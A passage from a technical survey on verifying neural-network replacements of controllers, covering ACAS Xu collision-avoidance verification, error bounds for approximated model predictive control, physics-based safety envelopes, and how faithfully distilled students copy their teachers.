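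The first search took less than a minute to find collisions that also happened without rounding. In one, a slow drone turns as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but too late. In another, the drone is moving clear of the path of an intruder behind it when the networks steer it back. A later search, limited to slow intruders, found a collision in which the advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the aircraft meet. When the advisory changes, the intruder is passing directly behind the drone, where the measured direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees.

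Random testing finds few of these cases. In batches of 1.5 million simulated random encounters at equal altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions, or one in about 88,000. When the vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained no collisions. The fastest drone in any simulated collision at equal altitude flew at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

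Bak and Tran proved the system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, in a proof that took 32 minutes. The proof covers networks that receive rounded states, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could enter and leave it between two checks.

Bak and Tran ran only the networks, not the original table, so their results do not show whether copying caused the collisions, even though the paper's title calls the compression unsafe. The late turn may well come from the original design, because a table with the same range would also start the turn too late. The sudden change of direction looks more like a fault of the networks. Directions of −180 and 180 degrees are the same, and a correctly computed table should have the same scores for both,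 but a network receives them as two very different numbers. The backward search only needs to run a controller, so someone with access to the table could use it to find out which collisions a perfect copy would reproduce.

### What other closed-loop studies proved

Most other tools work forwards, calculating every state the aircraft could reach from a set of starting states. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues used two such tools in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* on ten scenarios in which the aircraft fly at the same height. Each scenario covers a region of starting positions, for example 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 feet along the other. Both tools proved all ten safe. The ten regions cover only a small part of the possible encounters, so this result is consistent with the collisions Bak and Tran found with the same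 networks. The scenarios also assume a new advisory every two seconds rather than every second.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gave the first mathematically sound guarantees for the ACAS Xu networks in closed loop, but not a complete proof. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, its method could verify only 75 per cent of the region where the intruder approaches from the side. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports complete proofs, but only for two simplified systems.

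| Study | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bak and Tran | Early ACAS Xu networks, all speeds and directions | Collisions; a proof only for fast drones and rounded states |
| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Five of these networks, equal altitude, ten scenarios | Safe in all ten |
| *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* | ACAS Xu networks | Partial guarantees |
| *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* | Two simplified systems | Safe |

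Complete proofs can take a lot of computing time. Bak and Tran report that a forward proof for HCAS, a simplified system that gives turn advisories, took 227 processor-hours even though both speeds were fixed. Their method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same speeds in about two processor-hours (61 seconds on 128 virtual processors). But the forward method can allow for sensor errors and slow pilots, while theirs assumes there are none.

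### Controllers that can absorb errors

Agreement on single decisions does carry over to the whole system if the original can absorb errors of a known size. Some industrial controllers have this property. They use *model predictive control*, which works out each action by solving an optimisation problem. The controller measures the current state, predicts what different sequences of actions would lead to over the next *N* steps, and picks the cheapest sequence that respects all limits. It applies only the first action, then measures again and makes a new plan. For a linear system, the problem is to

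minimise Σ *ℓ(xᵢ, uᵢ)* + *V(x_N)*, subject to *xᵢ₊₁* = *Axᵢ* + *Buᵢ* and the limits on *x* and *u*.

Here *xᵢ* is the predicted state and *uᵢ* the action at step *i*, *ℓ* is the cost of one step, *V* is the cost of the final state, and the matrices *A* and *B* describe how the system moves.

Solving this problem can take too long for fast machinery, so engineers train a network to copy the controller. The copy is safe if the original is *robust*, meaning it keeps the system within its limits even when a disturbance of up to some size *d* changes every action. Robust controllers plan with tighter limits than the real ones, which leaves a margin for the disturbance.

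Let γ be the network's worst-case error, the largest difference from the original in any single component of the action, over all allowed states. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) states that if γ ≤ *d*, the network also keeps the system within its limits and brings it into a small region around its target. If a simple linear controller takes over inside that region, the system settles exactly at the target, a property called asymptotic stability.

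The result holds because the network's action always equals the original's action plus an error no larger than γ. The system therefore behaves as it would under the original with a disturbance that the original can withstand. A robust design withstands every sequence of disturbances up to size *d*, including the most harmful, so it doesn't matter how often the network's errors occur or whether they cluster.

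### Computing the worst-case error

To find γ, Schwan and colleagues use a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem that contains both ordinary numbers and yes-or-no variables. Each ReLU unit needs one yes-or-no variable to represent its two cases. The original is harder to write down because its action is the solution to another optimisation problem. They replace that problem with conditions that only its solution satisfies.

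For example, suppose a controller has a target action *w* but its output *u* cannot exceed 1, so it picks the *u* ≤ 1 closest to *w*. The solution is the only *u* ≤ 1 that satisfies *u* = *w* − λ for some λ ≥ 0, where either λ = 0 or *u* = 1. If *w* is 0.6, then λ = 0 and *u* = 0.6. If *w* is 1.3, then *u* = 1 and λ = 0.3. Each limit in the original controller's problem adds one such either-or choice. The solver then searches for the state where the original's action and the network's action differ most.

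Schwan and colleagues apply the method to a power converter, which changes the voltage of a direct current. The state is a current and a voltage, and the action is the share of time that a switch stays on. They designed a robust controller that tolerates disturbances of up to 0.1, then trained a network with two layers of 50 units on 5,000 of the controller's decisions. In the worst case, the network's output differed from the controller's by 0.073. Since this is below 0.1, the network respects the limits on current and voltage from every state in which the controller could do so.

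However, the network's errors use up most of the margin, which engineers normally want for real disturbances such as the distortion caused by the converter's own switching. If those disturbances act on the same input, only 0.027 remains for them.

### How large can the systems be?

The published examples are small. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, tested six systems of masses connected by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables and up to three inputs. The networks have 41 to 73 units. Calculating the worst-case error took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes. The errors ranged from 0.002 to 0.283, all below the limits derived in the paper, which ranged from 0.47 to 1.78.

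These limits are generous, partly because Fabiani and Goulart accepted a very slow guaranteed approach to the target. For two of the six systems, the limit is above 1.5. The original's actions always lie between −1 and 1, so a network that always output 0 would also pass for these two. This makes physical sense because the springs and dampers bring the masses to rest without control. Passing the test therefore shows that the network does not destabilise the system, but it doesn't show that the network controls the system well.

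A solver works faster if it knows a narrow range for each unit's input. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, compared ways of calculating these ranges. They trained 100 networks, each with six layers of 10 units, to control a system with four state variables. For each network, they gave the solver an hour to compute the worst-case error and another hour to compute a bound on the state after four steps.

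| Ranges for the units | Worst-case error: solved | Average time | State after four steps: solved | Average time | Time to calculate the ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple intervals | 67 | 1,238 s | 76 | 996 s | 0.03 s |
| Tighter, from linear programs | 68 | 982 s | 96 | 272 s | 85 s |
| Exact, from mixed-integer programs | 73 | 885 s | 100 | 5.7 s | 1,126 s |

(The average times cover only the problems that every method solved. The last column applies to the four-step problem; for the worst-case error, the ranges took at most 5.5 seconds.)

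Better ranges helped only a little with the worst-case error. Sosnin and Tsay think this is because most of the difficulty lies in encoding the original controller, which the ranges do not simplify. Even with exact ranges, 27 of the 100 worst-case error problems remained unsolved after an hour, for networks of only 60 units. For the state after four steps, exact ranges cut the solving time from 996 seconds to less than 6, but they took so long to calculate that they save time overall only when engineers ask several questions about the same network.

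*Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks* (Drummond, Duncan and colleagues, 2022) uses a different kind of optimisation, semidefinite programming, to calculate an upper limit on the error. This method also handles networks with other activation functions, such as tanh, but the limit may be higher than the true error.

### Judging the network by cost

A network can control a system safely even if its actions differ noticeably from the original's. Schwan and colleagues also copied an ordinary controller for the converter that had no designed margin, and the network's worst-case error was 0.24. They still proved that the system settles at its target, by checking the objective value of the network's actions instead of how close they are to the original's.

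Suppose the best plan from the current state costs 100, and the best plan that starts with the network's action costs 109. If the first step of the network's plan costs 10, the remaining cost falls from 100 to 99, even though the network's action was not the best one. If the remaining cost falls at every step by an amount that depends on the distance to the target, the system must eventually get there. The extra cost of the network's action therefore has to be less than the cost of the current step by at least that amount. This condition uses the original's definition of a good action but doesn't require the network to choose the same action as the original.

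Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, extend the idea to nonlinear systems. Let *r* be the distance from the target. Suppose that the cost of the best plan lies between *ar*² and *br*², that each step costs at least *qr*², and that the network's plan respects all limits and costs at most η*r*² + β more than the best one. If η is below *q* and the system starts in a suitable region, it ends up within a distance of

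√(β / (*a*(1 − ρ))), where ρ = 1 − (*q* − η)/*b*.

With *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *q* = 1, η = 0.5 and β = 0.01, ρ is 0.75 and the final distance is at most 0.2. If β is 0, the system reaches the target.

The result requires this limit on the extra cost to hold in every state of the region. Wang and colleagues' method estimates the limit from random samples, so the limit holds for most states with high confidence. They point out that this alone does not prove that the closed loop is safe, since the limit can fail in the remaining states.

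### Testing whole runs

Mixed-integer programs of this kind work for linear systems. For nonlinear ones, Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, test a network on entire runs. They design a robust controller, train a copy and let the copy control a simulated system from random starting states until it is close to the target. A run succeeds if the network's action stays within the tolerated error of the original's at every step. After *p* runs, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that

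probability of success ≥ observed share of successes − √(ln(2/δ) / (2*p*)).

Counting whole runs rather than single decisions measures safety over an entire flight or production batch. It also tests the states that the network's own decisions lead to. The resulting guarantee holds only for starting states drawn in the same way as those in the sample.

The formula requires about 26,500 runs to show with 99 per cent confidence that the chance of success is at least 99 per cent, even if every run succeeds. The exact calculation for an independent random sample requires only 459 runs if none fail. Schwan and colleagues report that Hertneck and colleagues needed roughly 500 hours of computing to verify stability with a probability of 99 per cent. Much of that computing time may therefore be due to the choice of inequality.

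Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) also use this approach in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*. They fix the tolerated error in advance, then alternate between training the network and testing it until the error is within that limit with the required probability.

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace the statistical test with a condition on the training data. Suppose the network's error is at most *e* at every training point, and that moving a distance *s* changes the original's action by at most *L₁s* and the network's by at most *L₂s*. The error at any state is then at most *e* + (*L₁* + *L₂*)*s*, where *s* is the distance to the nearest training point. To keep it within the tolerated error *d*, every state needs a training point no further away than

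(*d* − *e*) / (*L₁* + *L₂*).

With *d* = 0.1, *e* = 0.05 and *L₁* + *L₂* = 5, that distance is 0.01. If each state variable ranges from 0 to 1 and distance is the largest difference in any variable, a grid needs 50 points per variable, which is 6.25 million points for four variables and 39 trillion for eight. The original's action can change more abruptly at some boundaries, so the nearby training point has to be on the same side of any such boundary. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a dense grid does not ensure this. They suggest estimating *L₁* numerically, but the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low.

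### Where the margin comes from

All the methods that compare actions require the original system to have a proven margin for error. None of the aircraft studies provides one for the ACAS Xu table. Such a margin would be hard even to define, because a left turn in place of a right turn is not a small error.

The table's scores allow a weaker guarantee. If every score a network outputs is within ε of the table's, the advisory it picks scores at most 2ε below the best one in the table. Over 60 decisions, the expected total score falls by at most 120ε. This limits the average loss under the designers' model of how aircraft move, but it doesn't rule out a collision in any particular encounter.

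The size of a margin depends on the physical system as well as the controller. Alsmeier and colleagues calculate how far the state can drift from a plan within *n* steps if every action is wrong by up to *d*:

*K* × *d* × (*Lⁿ* − 1) / (*L* − 1).

*K* bounds how strongly an error in the action moves the state, and *L* bounds how much the system magnifies an existing difference in one step. With *K* = 1 and *d* = 0.1, the drift never exceeds 1 if *L* is 0.9. If *L* is 1.1, it can reach 1.6 after 10 steps and 5.7 after 20. Although the controller replans at every step, each plan must leave room for this drift within the limits. If the system magnifies errors, a long plan may leave the controller no room to act.

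Engineers therefore usually have to design the margin before they train the network. Schwan and colleagues could not apply the worst-case-error theorem to the converter's ordinary controller, so they built a robust version with tighter limits, doubled the number of steps it plans ahead from 10 to 20, and copied that version instead. A company that did the same with a trusted controller would be using a new system as its reference, which would have a mathematical proof but not the old controller's service record.

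## What if the old system is itself wrong?

Comparing a replacement with its original cannot show whether the original was right, so Boniol and colleagues also tested the ACAS Xu tables in their April 2026 study. Using their decision diagrams, they checked every state of the five tables (one for each previous advisory) against ten properties that Katz and colleagues had written in 2017 to verify the early networks. Four of the ten properties fail on at least one table.

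Property 7 rules out strong turns when the aircraft are far apart vertically. The tables violate this property in some states where the previous advisory was a weak turn. Property 5 requires the system to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, 11 to 23 degrees to the left of the drone's nose, and flying in the opposite direction. The tables sometimes advise something else when the previous advisory was a weak or strong right turn.

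The other two properties are about costs. In these tables and networks, each advisory has a cost and the lowest one wins.

| Property | Requirement | Result for the networks in 2017 | Previous advisories for which the table fails in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, clear of conflict costs at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 of 45 networks, 4 undecided | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
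| 2 | In the same states, clear of conflict is not the most expensive advisory | Broken by 35 of 36 networks | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 5 | Strong right if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | Proved for the one network tested | Weak right, strong right |
| 7 | No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | Undecided for the one network tested | Weak left, weak right |

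The 2017 results only partly support Boniol and colleagues' conclusion that several properties proved for the networks do not hold for the tables. The networks also broke property 2, and Katz and colleagues' program ran out of time on property 7. They proved property 5 only when the previous advisory was clear of conflict, and the table for that case also satisfies it. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) also checks each of properties 5 to 10 on only one network. Only property 1 held for the networks under conditions where the tables now break it.

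Property 1 is also hard to interpret, because the decision diagrams store only the winning advisory, not its cost. Boniol and colleagues do not explain how they restated properties 1 and 2. They may have replaced both with "the advisory is clear of conflict", which would explain why the two fail on the same three tables. But that would be a different requirement. Suppose a weak left turn costs 1,000, clear of conflict 1,100 and every other advisory 2,000. The system advises the turn, so the restated property fails, although both original properties hold. Boniol and colleagues confirmed each violation in the tables, which contain the costs, but they do not say whether they compared costs or only advisories.

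The tables are also newer than the ones the networks copied. The older tables may have satisfied properties that the newer ones violate, so these results do not show that the networks corrected a fault in the originals.

### Is the table or the property at fault?

Perhaps the table is the standard and the properties are badly stated. Katz and colleagues decided that the violations of property 2 were acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn, clear of conflict can score poorly even when the intruder is far away. Property 5 is also questionable. Its 2017 version applies when the aircraft are at the same height and less than 400 feet apart, which already counts as a near mid-air collision under the 500-foot definition that Bak and Tran use. A violation is therefore weak evidence of how well the table prevents such encounters.

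The other reading is that the properties are the standard and the tables have faults. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) treats property 2 as the standard and alters 34 networks until they satisfy it, although Katz and colleagues had accepted the behaviour that violates it. Of the tables' violations, the one of property 7 looks most like a real fault. When the vertical separation is large, the tables never advise a strong turn after another strong turn, but they sometimes do after a weak one. It is hard to see why a drone with plenty of vertical separation should turn harder only if it was turning gently before. The designers may have a reason, and they can examine the specific encounter in each violation.

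Boniol and colleagues ask whether the "ground truth" should be the tables' exact decisions or higher-level statements of what the system should do. They leave the question open, although in the same conclusion they call the tables the "ground-truth decision logic". The answer matters for certification because, in the case for networks with safety nets, agreement with the tables counts as compliance. If the tables are wrong in some state, a perfect safety net reproduces the error.

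### Networks that outperform their table

Researchers can use simulated encounters to compare a table with a network without assuming that either is right. In 2018 Julian and colleagues simulated 1.5 million encounters with their single large network. It had 127 near mid-air collisions per million encounters, compared with 155 for the table. It also issued fewer alerts and reversed its turns less often.

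They then revised the table and tested it against the 45 small networks in 10 million encounters. A *split advisory* occurs when the system declares an encounter clear and then has to alert again.

| System | Near collisions per million | Encounters with an alert | With a reversal | With a split advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 147.2 | 67.05% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| First small networks | 184.6 | 56.68% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
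| With one penalty handled separately | 156.4 | 60.98% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| Final networks | 145.1 | 65.13% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The final networks did better than the table on every measure except reversals. They had about 21 fewer near collisions per 10 million encounters, but two independent runs of the same system would typically differ by about 50, so this is weak evidence that the networks are safer. The reductions in alerts and split advisories are much too large to be due to chance.

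Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the networks' smoother scores between grid points. In one simulated encounter where only the network avoided a near collision, it alerted seven seconds before the table did. In another, it turned in the opposite direction from the table. A specification that required the network to match the table's advisory for every sensor reading would have counted both decisions as faults.

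Deviating from the table sometimes made the networks worse. The first small networks had 25 per cent more near collisions than the table, and the changes that reduced this number brought their behaviour closer to the table's. The table penalises the "clear of conflict" advisory when the drone is already turning and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if they flew straight on. This penalty creates a sharp jump in the scores, which the networks copied badly. In one of the changes, Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and used a formula to add it back to the networks' outputs.

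An agreement rate counts helpful and harmful deviations alike, and averages over simulated encounters can hide the harmful ones. Bak and Tran point out that a system can reduce total collisions and still cause some that would not have happened without it. In one encounter from the previous section, for example, the networks steered the drone back into an intruder's path.

### Safety specifications from the laws of motion

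Engineers can also work out from the laws of motion where each advisory is safe, without consulting the table. Jeannin and colleagues did this for the version of ACAS X that tells pilots to climb or descend. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives their safety theorem in this form, with *L* standing for "the current advisory is safe":

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)\*] nocol

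If the starting conditions hold and the current advisory is safe, the system can go through any number of rounds without a collision. In each round, it either issues a new advisory that passes the test *L* or keeps the old one, and then the aircraft accelerate and move.

To define *L*, one calculates the flight path that an advisory leads to. Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. It accelerates upwards at *a* = 8.04 feet per second squared, a quarter of gravity, until it reaches *v* = 25. After that, the height it has gained in *t* seconds is

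*h(t)* = *vt* − *v*² / (2*a*).

The aircraft climbs 211 feet in 10 seconds. If an intruder in level flight arrives then, the aircraft must be at least 100 feet above it, so the advisory is safe for any intruder up to 111 feet above the aircraft's present height. If the intruder arrives after 5 seconds, the aircraft has climbed only 86 feet, so the intruder must be at least 14 feet below the aircraft's present height.

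Jeannin and colleagues compared such regions with the advisories in the ACAS X table. They proved that parts of the table were safe, but they also found situations in which following it could lead to a near mid-air collision. They reported these situations to the developers. A network that reproduced the table perfectly would have had the same faults.

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to networks for VCAS, the simplified climb-or-descend system. It used a more permissive condition because a system can still change its advisory later. An advisory is *safeable* if, after the pilot has followed it for one second, the strongest available advisory in the same or the opposite direction would still prevent a collision. The network violates the specification if it gives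 an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one exists.

A verification program ran 42,032 searches and found 3,957 counterexamples. In about two-thirds of the counterexamples, the network's advice was "clear of conflict." In some of these, a collision was about to happen. The 2019 study suggests correcting the underlying policy as well as the network.

Other counterexamples come from a weakness in the specification. In some encounters, only climbing is safeable on one side of a single point, and only descending is safeable on the other. A network would have to switch advisories at exactly that point to pass, which an approximation will almost never do. Julian and colleagues propose checking only the states where at least two advisories are safeable, which leaves a small region for the switch. So an independent specification can also be wrong, and someone has to examine its counterexamples before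 blaming the network.

### Permitting every safe action

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a general way to carry such proofs over to networks. It starts from a *control envelope*, a model that permits many actions in each state, and a proof that any controller choosing among those actions stays safe.

Suppose a car on cruise control is travelling 10 metres per second faster than the car in front, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and chooses once a second whether to brake or keep its speed. If it brakes immediately, it needs a gap of at least 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to match the other car's speed without hitting it. If it keeps its speed for a second first, it needs another 10 metres, or 20 in total. The envelope therefore permits both actions at a gap of 50 metres, but only braking at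 15 metres. The network may choose any permitted action, for instance to save energy or make the ride more comfortable, even if an older controller would have chosen differently.

VerSAILLE turns the envelope into a condition on single decisions:

state is in the proven region → the network's action is permitted.

If a verification program proves this for all states, the network is safe indefinitely. The program does not have to simulate the vehicles' motion, because the envelope's proof already covers it.

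Teuber and colleagues used Jeannin and colleagues' envelope to check eight VCAS networks for intruders in level flight, leaving out clear-of-conflict advisories. They proved two networks safe, those for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend". The other six failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one case, the advisory switched from climb to descend, and an avoidable near collision followed six seconds later.

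The study did not test the VCAS table, so it does not show which of these faults the networks inherited. An envelope also covers only safety, so a system could satisfy it and still alert pilots far too often. The designers balanced collisions against unnecessary alerts through their choice of rewards and penalties, which is built into the table but not the envelope. The table is therefore still a useful reference for choosing among safe options.

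### Faults on both sides at Philips

The Philips case from the first section shows how engineers can settle disagreements between an old and a new version when neither has a formal specification. Schuts and colleagues compared models made up of states and the transitions between them.

The models came from a finite number of tests and could be wrong, so the procedure begins by replaying each counterexample on the two real programs. If a program behaves differently from its model, the tool must relearn that model. If both models are accurate, engineers decide which program's output is unsatisfactory and change that program.

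| Stage (nine kinds of input) | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 8 states, 43 transitions | 3 states, 8 transitions |
| After a repair to the new version | 8 states, 43 transitions | 7 states, 36 transitions |
| After a repair to the old version | 7 states, 36 transitions | 7 states, 36 transitions |

The first fault was in the new version, which treated switching the system off the same way as two service commands. The second was in the old version, which did not respond to the off button. The engineers found a message about this in the program's log, traced it to the source code and judged the behaviour clearly wrong without needing a specification.

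The comparison revealed the old fault only because people had written the new version. A network that had learned the old version's outputs perfectly would also have ignored the off button, so the tool would have found no difference.

Even at Philips, the two versions were not fully independent. They shared 1,117 lines of code, more than half of the 2,028 lines that ran in the old configuration. A fault in the shared lines could affect both versions in the same way and never appear as a difference.

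### Using a reference that contains errors

Suppose the old system makes the wrong yes-or-no decision on a share *e* of inputs, and its replacement disagrees with it on a smaller share *d*. The replacement's error rate is then between *e* − *d*, if every disagreement corrects an old error, and *e* + *d*, if every disagreement introduces a new one. If *e* is 2 per cent and *d* is 1 per cent, the replacement's error rate is between 1 and 3 per cent. If the two systems always agree, it is 2 per cent, the same as the old system's.

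At these rates, the original makes 20,000 errors on a million inputs, and the two systems disagree on 10,000. Suppose experts review the disagreements and find that the replacement was right in 7,000 and the original in 3,000. The replacement then makes 16,000 errors. Correcting the 3,000 new ones would leave 13,000 that both systems make, so further comparison cannot find them.

Engineers can find shared errors only by checking the inputs on which the systems agree against something other than the original, such as the safeable regions. It makes sense to check the original this way before copying it. If experts decide it is wrong in certain states, the specification can require a different condition there and agreement everywhere else. Similarly, the 2023 repair study compares each repaired network with the unrepaired one on more than 24 million grid points and leaves out the points where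 the unrepaired network broke the property.

Someone also needs the authority to decide on such exceptions. At Philips, the team could change both programs. The ACAS Xu tables are part of a published standard, so a company that trains a network on them can report a suspected fault but cannot correct the standard on its own.

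## How faithfully do distilled models copy their teachers?

Engineers often use distillation when a large neural network costs too much to run. They train a smaller network, the student, to copy the large one, the teacher. Students often copy their teachers badly, even in experiments where the student is large enough to represent the teacher exactly. They also sometimes pick up things that nobody meant them to copy.

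### Learning from soft labels

An ordinary label for a picture names one class, such as "cat". A trained classifier instead gives every class a probability, and researchers call this list a *soft label*. A soft label can show that a particular cat looks a little like a dog and nothing like a truck.

Hinton and colleagues proposed the standard form of distillation in 2015. It repeats four steps:

1. The teacher scores every class for a training input.
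2. A program divides these scores by a number τ, the *temperature*, and turns them into probabilities *pⱼ* with the softmax formula. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.
3. The program does the same with the student's scores, which gives the probabilities *qⱼ*.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

α · (−log *q*(correct class)) + (1 − α) · (−τ² Σ *pⱼ* log *qⱼ*).

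The first term rewards the student for giving the true class a high probability at a temperature of 1, and the second rewards it for matching the teacher. The number α sets the balance between them, and with α = 0 the student learns only from the teacher. The factor τ² keeps the corrections from becoming tiny at high temperatures.

Suppose a teacher and a half-trained student give a picture these scores:

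| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's scores | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Teacher's probabilities, τ = 1 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Teacher's probabilities, τ = 4 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |
| Student's scores | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Student's probabilities, τ = 1 | 90.9% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Student's probabilities, τ = 4 | 51.4% | 24.3% | 24.3% |

At a temperature of 4 and with α = 0, the student's loss is 16.08. The lowest possible loss is 15.24, which the student would reach by matching the teacher's probabilities exactly. Training corrects each score in proportion to τ(*pⱼ* − *qⱼ*), which raises the student's score for dog and lowers its score for truck. At a temperature of 1, the correction is larger for dog (0.07) than for truck (0.04). At 4, it is larger for truck (0.48) than for dog (0.35), although the teacher rates truck as almost impossible. A high temperature therefore makes the student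 use more of its capacity to match the teacher on unlikely options.

### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how well the student matches its teacher's predictions, whether or not they are right. The simplest measure is agreement on test inputs, which depends only on each network's top choice. In the example they both choose cat, so agreement counts the student as a perfect match. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities:

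KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *pⱼ* log(*pⱼ* / *qⱼ*).

The measure is 0 only if the teacher's and student's lists of probabilities are identical. Here it is 0.078 at a temperature of 1, mostly because the student assigns too little probability to "dog".

Two accurate networks often agree even if neither has copied the other. If one is right on 75 per cent of inputs and the other on 95 per cent, both must be right, and so agree, on at least 70 per cent. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues therefore also tested students of a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did, so much of the agreement between a teacher and its student may come from both being good at the task.

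### Students that could match their teacher but did not

Stanton and colleagues first tested an easy case. They trained a small network on 200 handwritten digits, then distilled it into a second network with the same architecture, using 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 more images of characters. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99 per cent of test cases.

The next experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and a deeper network called ResNet-56. The student again had the same architecture as the teacher, so copying the teacher's weights would have given a perfect match, but agreement on test images stayed below 80 per cent. Adding synthetic images to the student's training data raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. With few extra images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only because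 it was an imperfect copy.

When the teacher was a group of three networks with averaged predictions, more data improved the student's agreement with the teacher and slightly improved the student's accuracy. Such a group is considerably more accurate than a single network, so the student has more to gain from copying it.

Stanton and colleagues tested several possible causes of the poor match:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
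|---|---|---|
| The student is too small | Use an identical student, or a larger one for a group of teachers | Size made very little difference |
| The problem is specific to one design or data set | Use another type of network, larger photographs and film reviews | Fidelity was low there too |
| The student sees too few kinds of input | Add altered, blended and synthetic images | At best 86% agreement, against 84.5% with simple crops and flips |
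| The teacher has already seen the student's training images | Train the student on images new to the teacher | At best about 85% agreement |
| Training fails to find matching weights | Measure agreement on the student's own training images | As low as 60% with heavily altered images |

In the last test, many students had not matched the teacher even on the inputs they trained on. More varied images gave students more information about the teacher but also made the teacher's answers harder to fit.

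Longer training barely helped. In an experiment with a smaller network, agreement on the training images rose from 79 per cent after 300 passes through the data to 83 per cent after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students part of the way towards the answer, with the weights

λ · (teacher's final weights) + (1 − λ) · (random weights).

Training produced a student that matched the teacher poorly when λ was 0.25 or below, but reached nearly 100 per cent agreement when λ was 0.375 or above. Weights that match the teacher therefore exist, but ordinary training does not find them when the student starts too far from them.

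### Does a closer copy perform better?

As with any replacement, a student's accuracy can differ from its teacher's by no more than the rate at which the two disagree. In the experiment with the smaller network, the teacher was right on 70.5 per cent of test images and agreed with its students on about 77 per cent. On those figures alone, a student's accuracy could be anywhere between 48 and 93 per cent. When agreement is this low, a change of a few points in it is weak evidence about accuracy.

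How much distillation helps depends heavily on the amount of training data. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical students, one on true labels and the other on soft labels from a teacher that had seen the full data set. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 images, the student trained on true labels reached 35.4 per cent accuracy and the distilled one 60.8 per cent. With all the images, distillation raised accuracy by only 2.1 points, from 74.4 per cent.

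In these experiments, students that gained more agreement with the teacher also gained more accuracy. Lanzillotta and colleagues present this as a revision of the 2021 findings, although their students never matched the teacher perfectly either. The two results are compatible. A teacher trained on ten times as much data has learned much that the student cannot learn from its own images, so copying it more closely helps. When both have trained on the same data, the student has much less to gain from copying, and a closer copy also repeats more of the teacher's mistakes.

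The results for language models are less clear. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation raised the smallest model's average mathematics score by 10.4 points, but the largest model's by only 0.2. They then used rank correlation to check whether students that agreed more with their teachers also did better. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same on both measures, and −1 means it is reversed.

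The correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.09 on six sets of mathematics problems, and only two were statistically significant. On eight sets of common-sense questions, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and none was significant. The similarity between a student's written reasoning and the teacher's was also a poor predictor of how well the student did.

These correlations are hard to interpret. Ramesh and colleagues use "student performance" for both a model's score and its improvement, and do not say which they correlated with agreement. They also seem to pool models of different sizes, and larger students agreed less with the teacher after distillation. The negative correlations therefore do not show that making a given student a closer copy of its teacher would harm it.

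When Ramesh and colleagues added strong random noise to a teacher's scores, one student's accuracy in mathematics fell from 56 to 6 per cent. Using a teacher that had not been trained on the task could lower a student's performance by up to 40 per cent. A student can therefore depend heavily on its teacher, even if small differences in how closely students agree with their teacher do not predict which student will do best.

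*Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compares several pairs of image networks and finds that accuracy gains varied between pairs while agreement between student and teacher stayed flat. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why accuracy and agreement can diverge. If the teacher misses part of the real task, a student can keep getting closer to the teacher without getting better at the task, and engineers who track only the distillation loss would mistake this for progress.

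### Compressed models that give different answers

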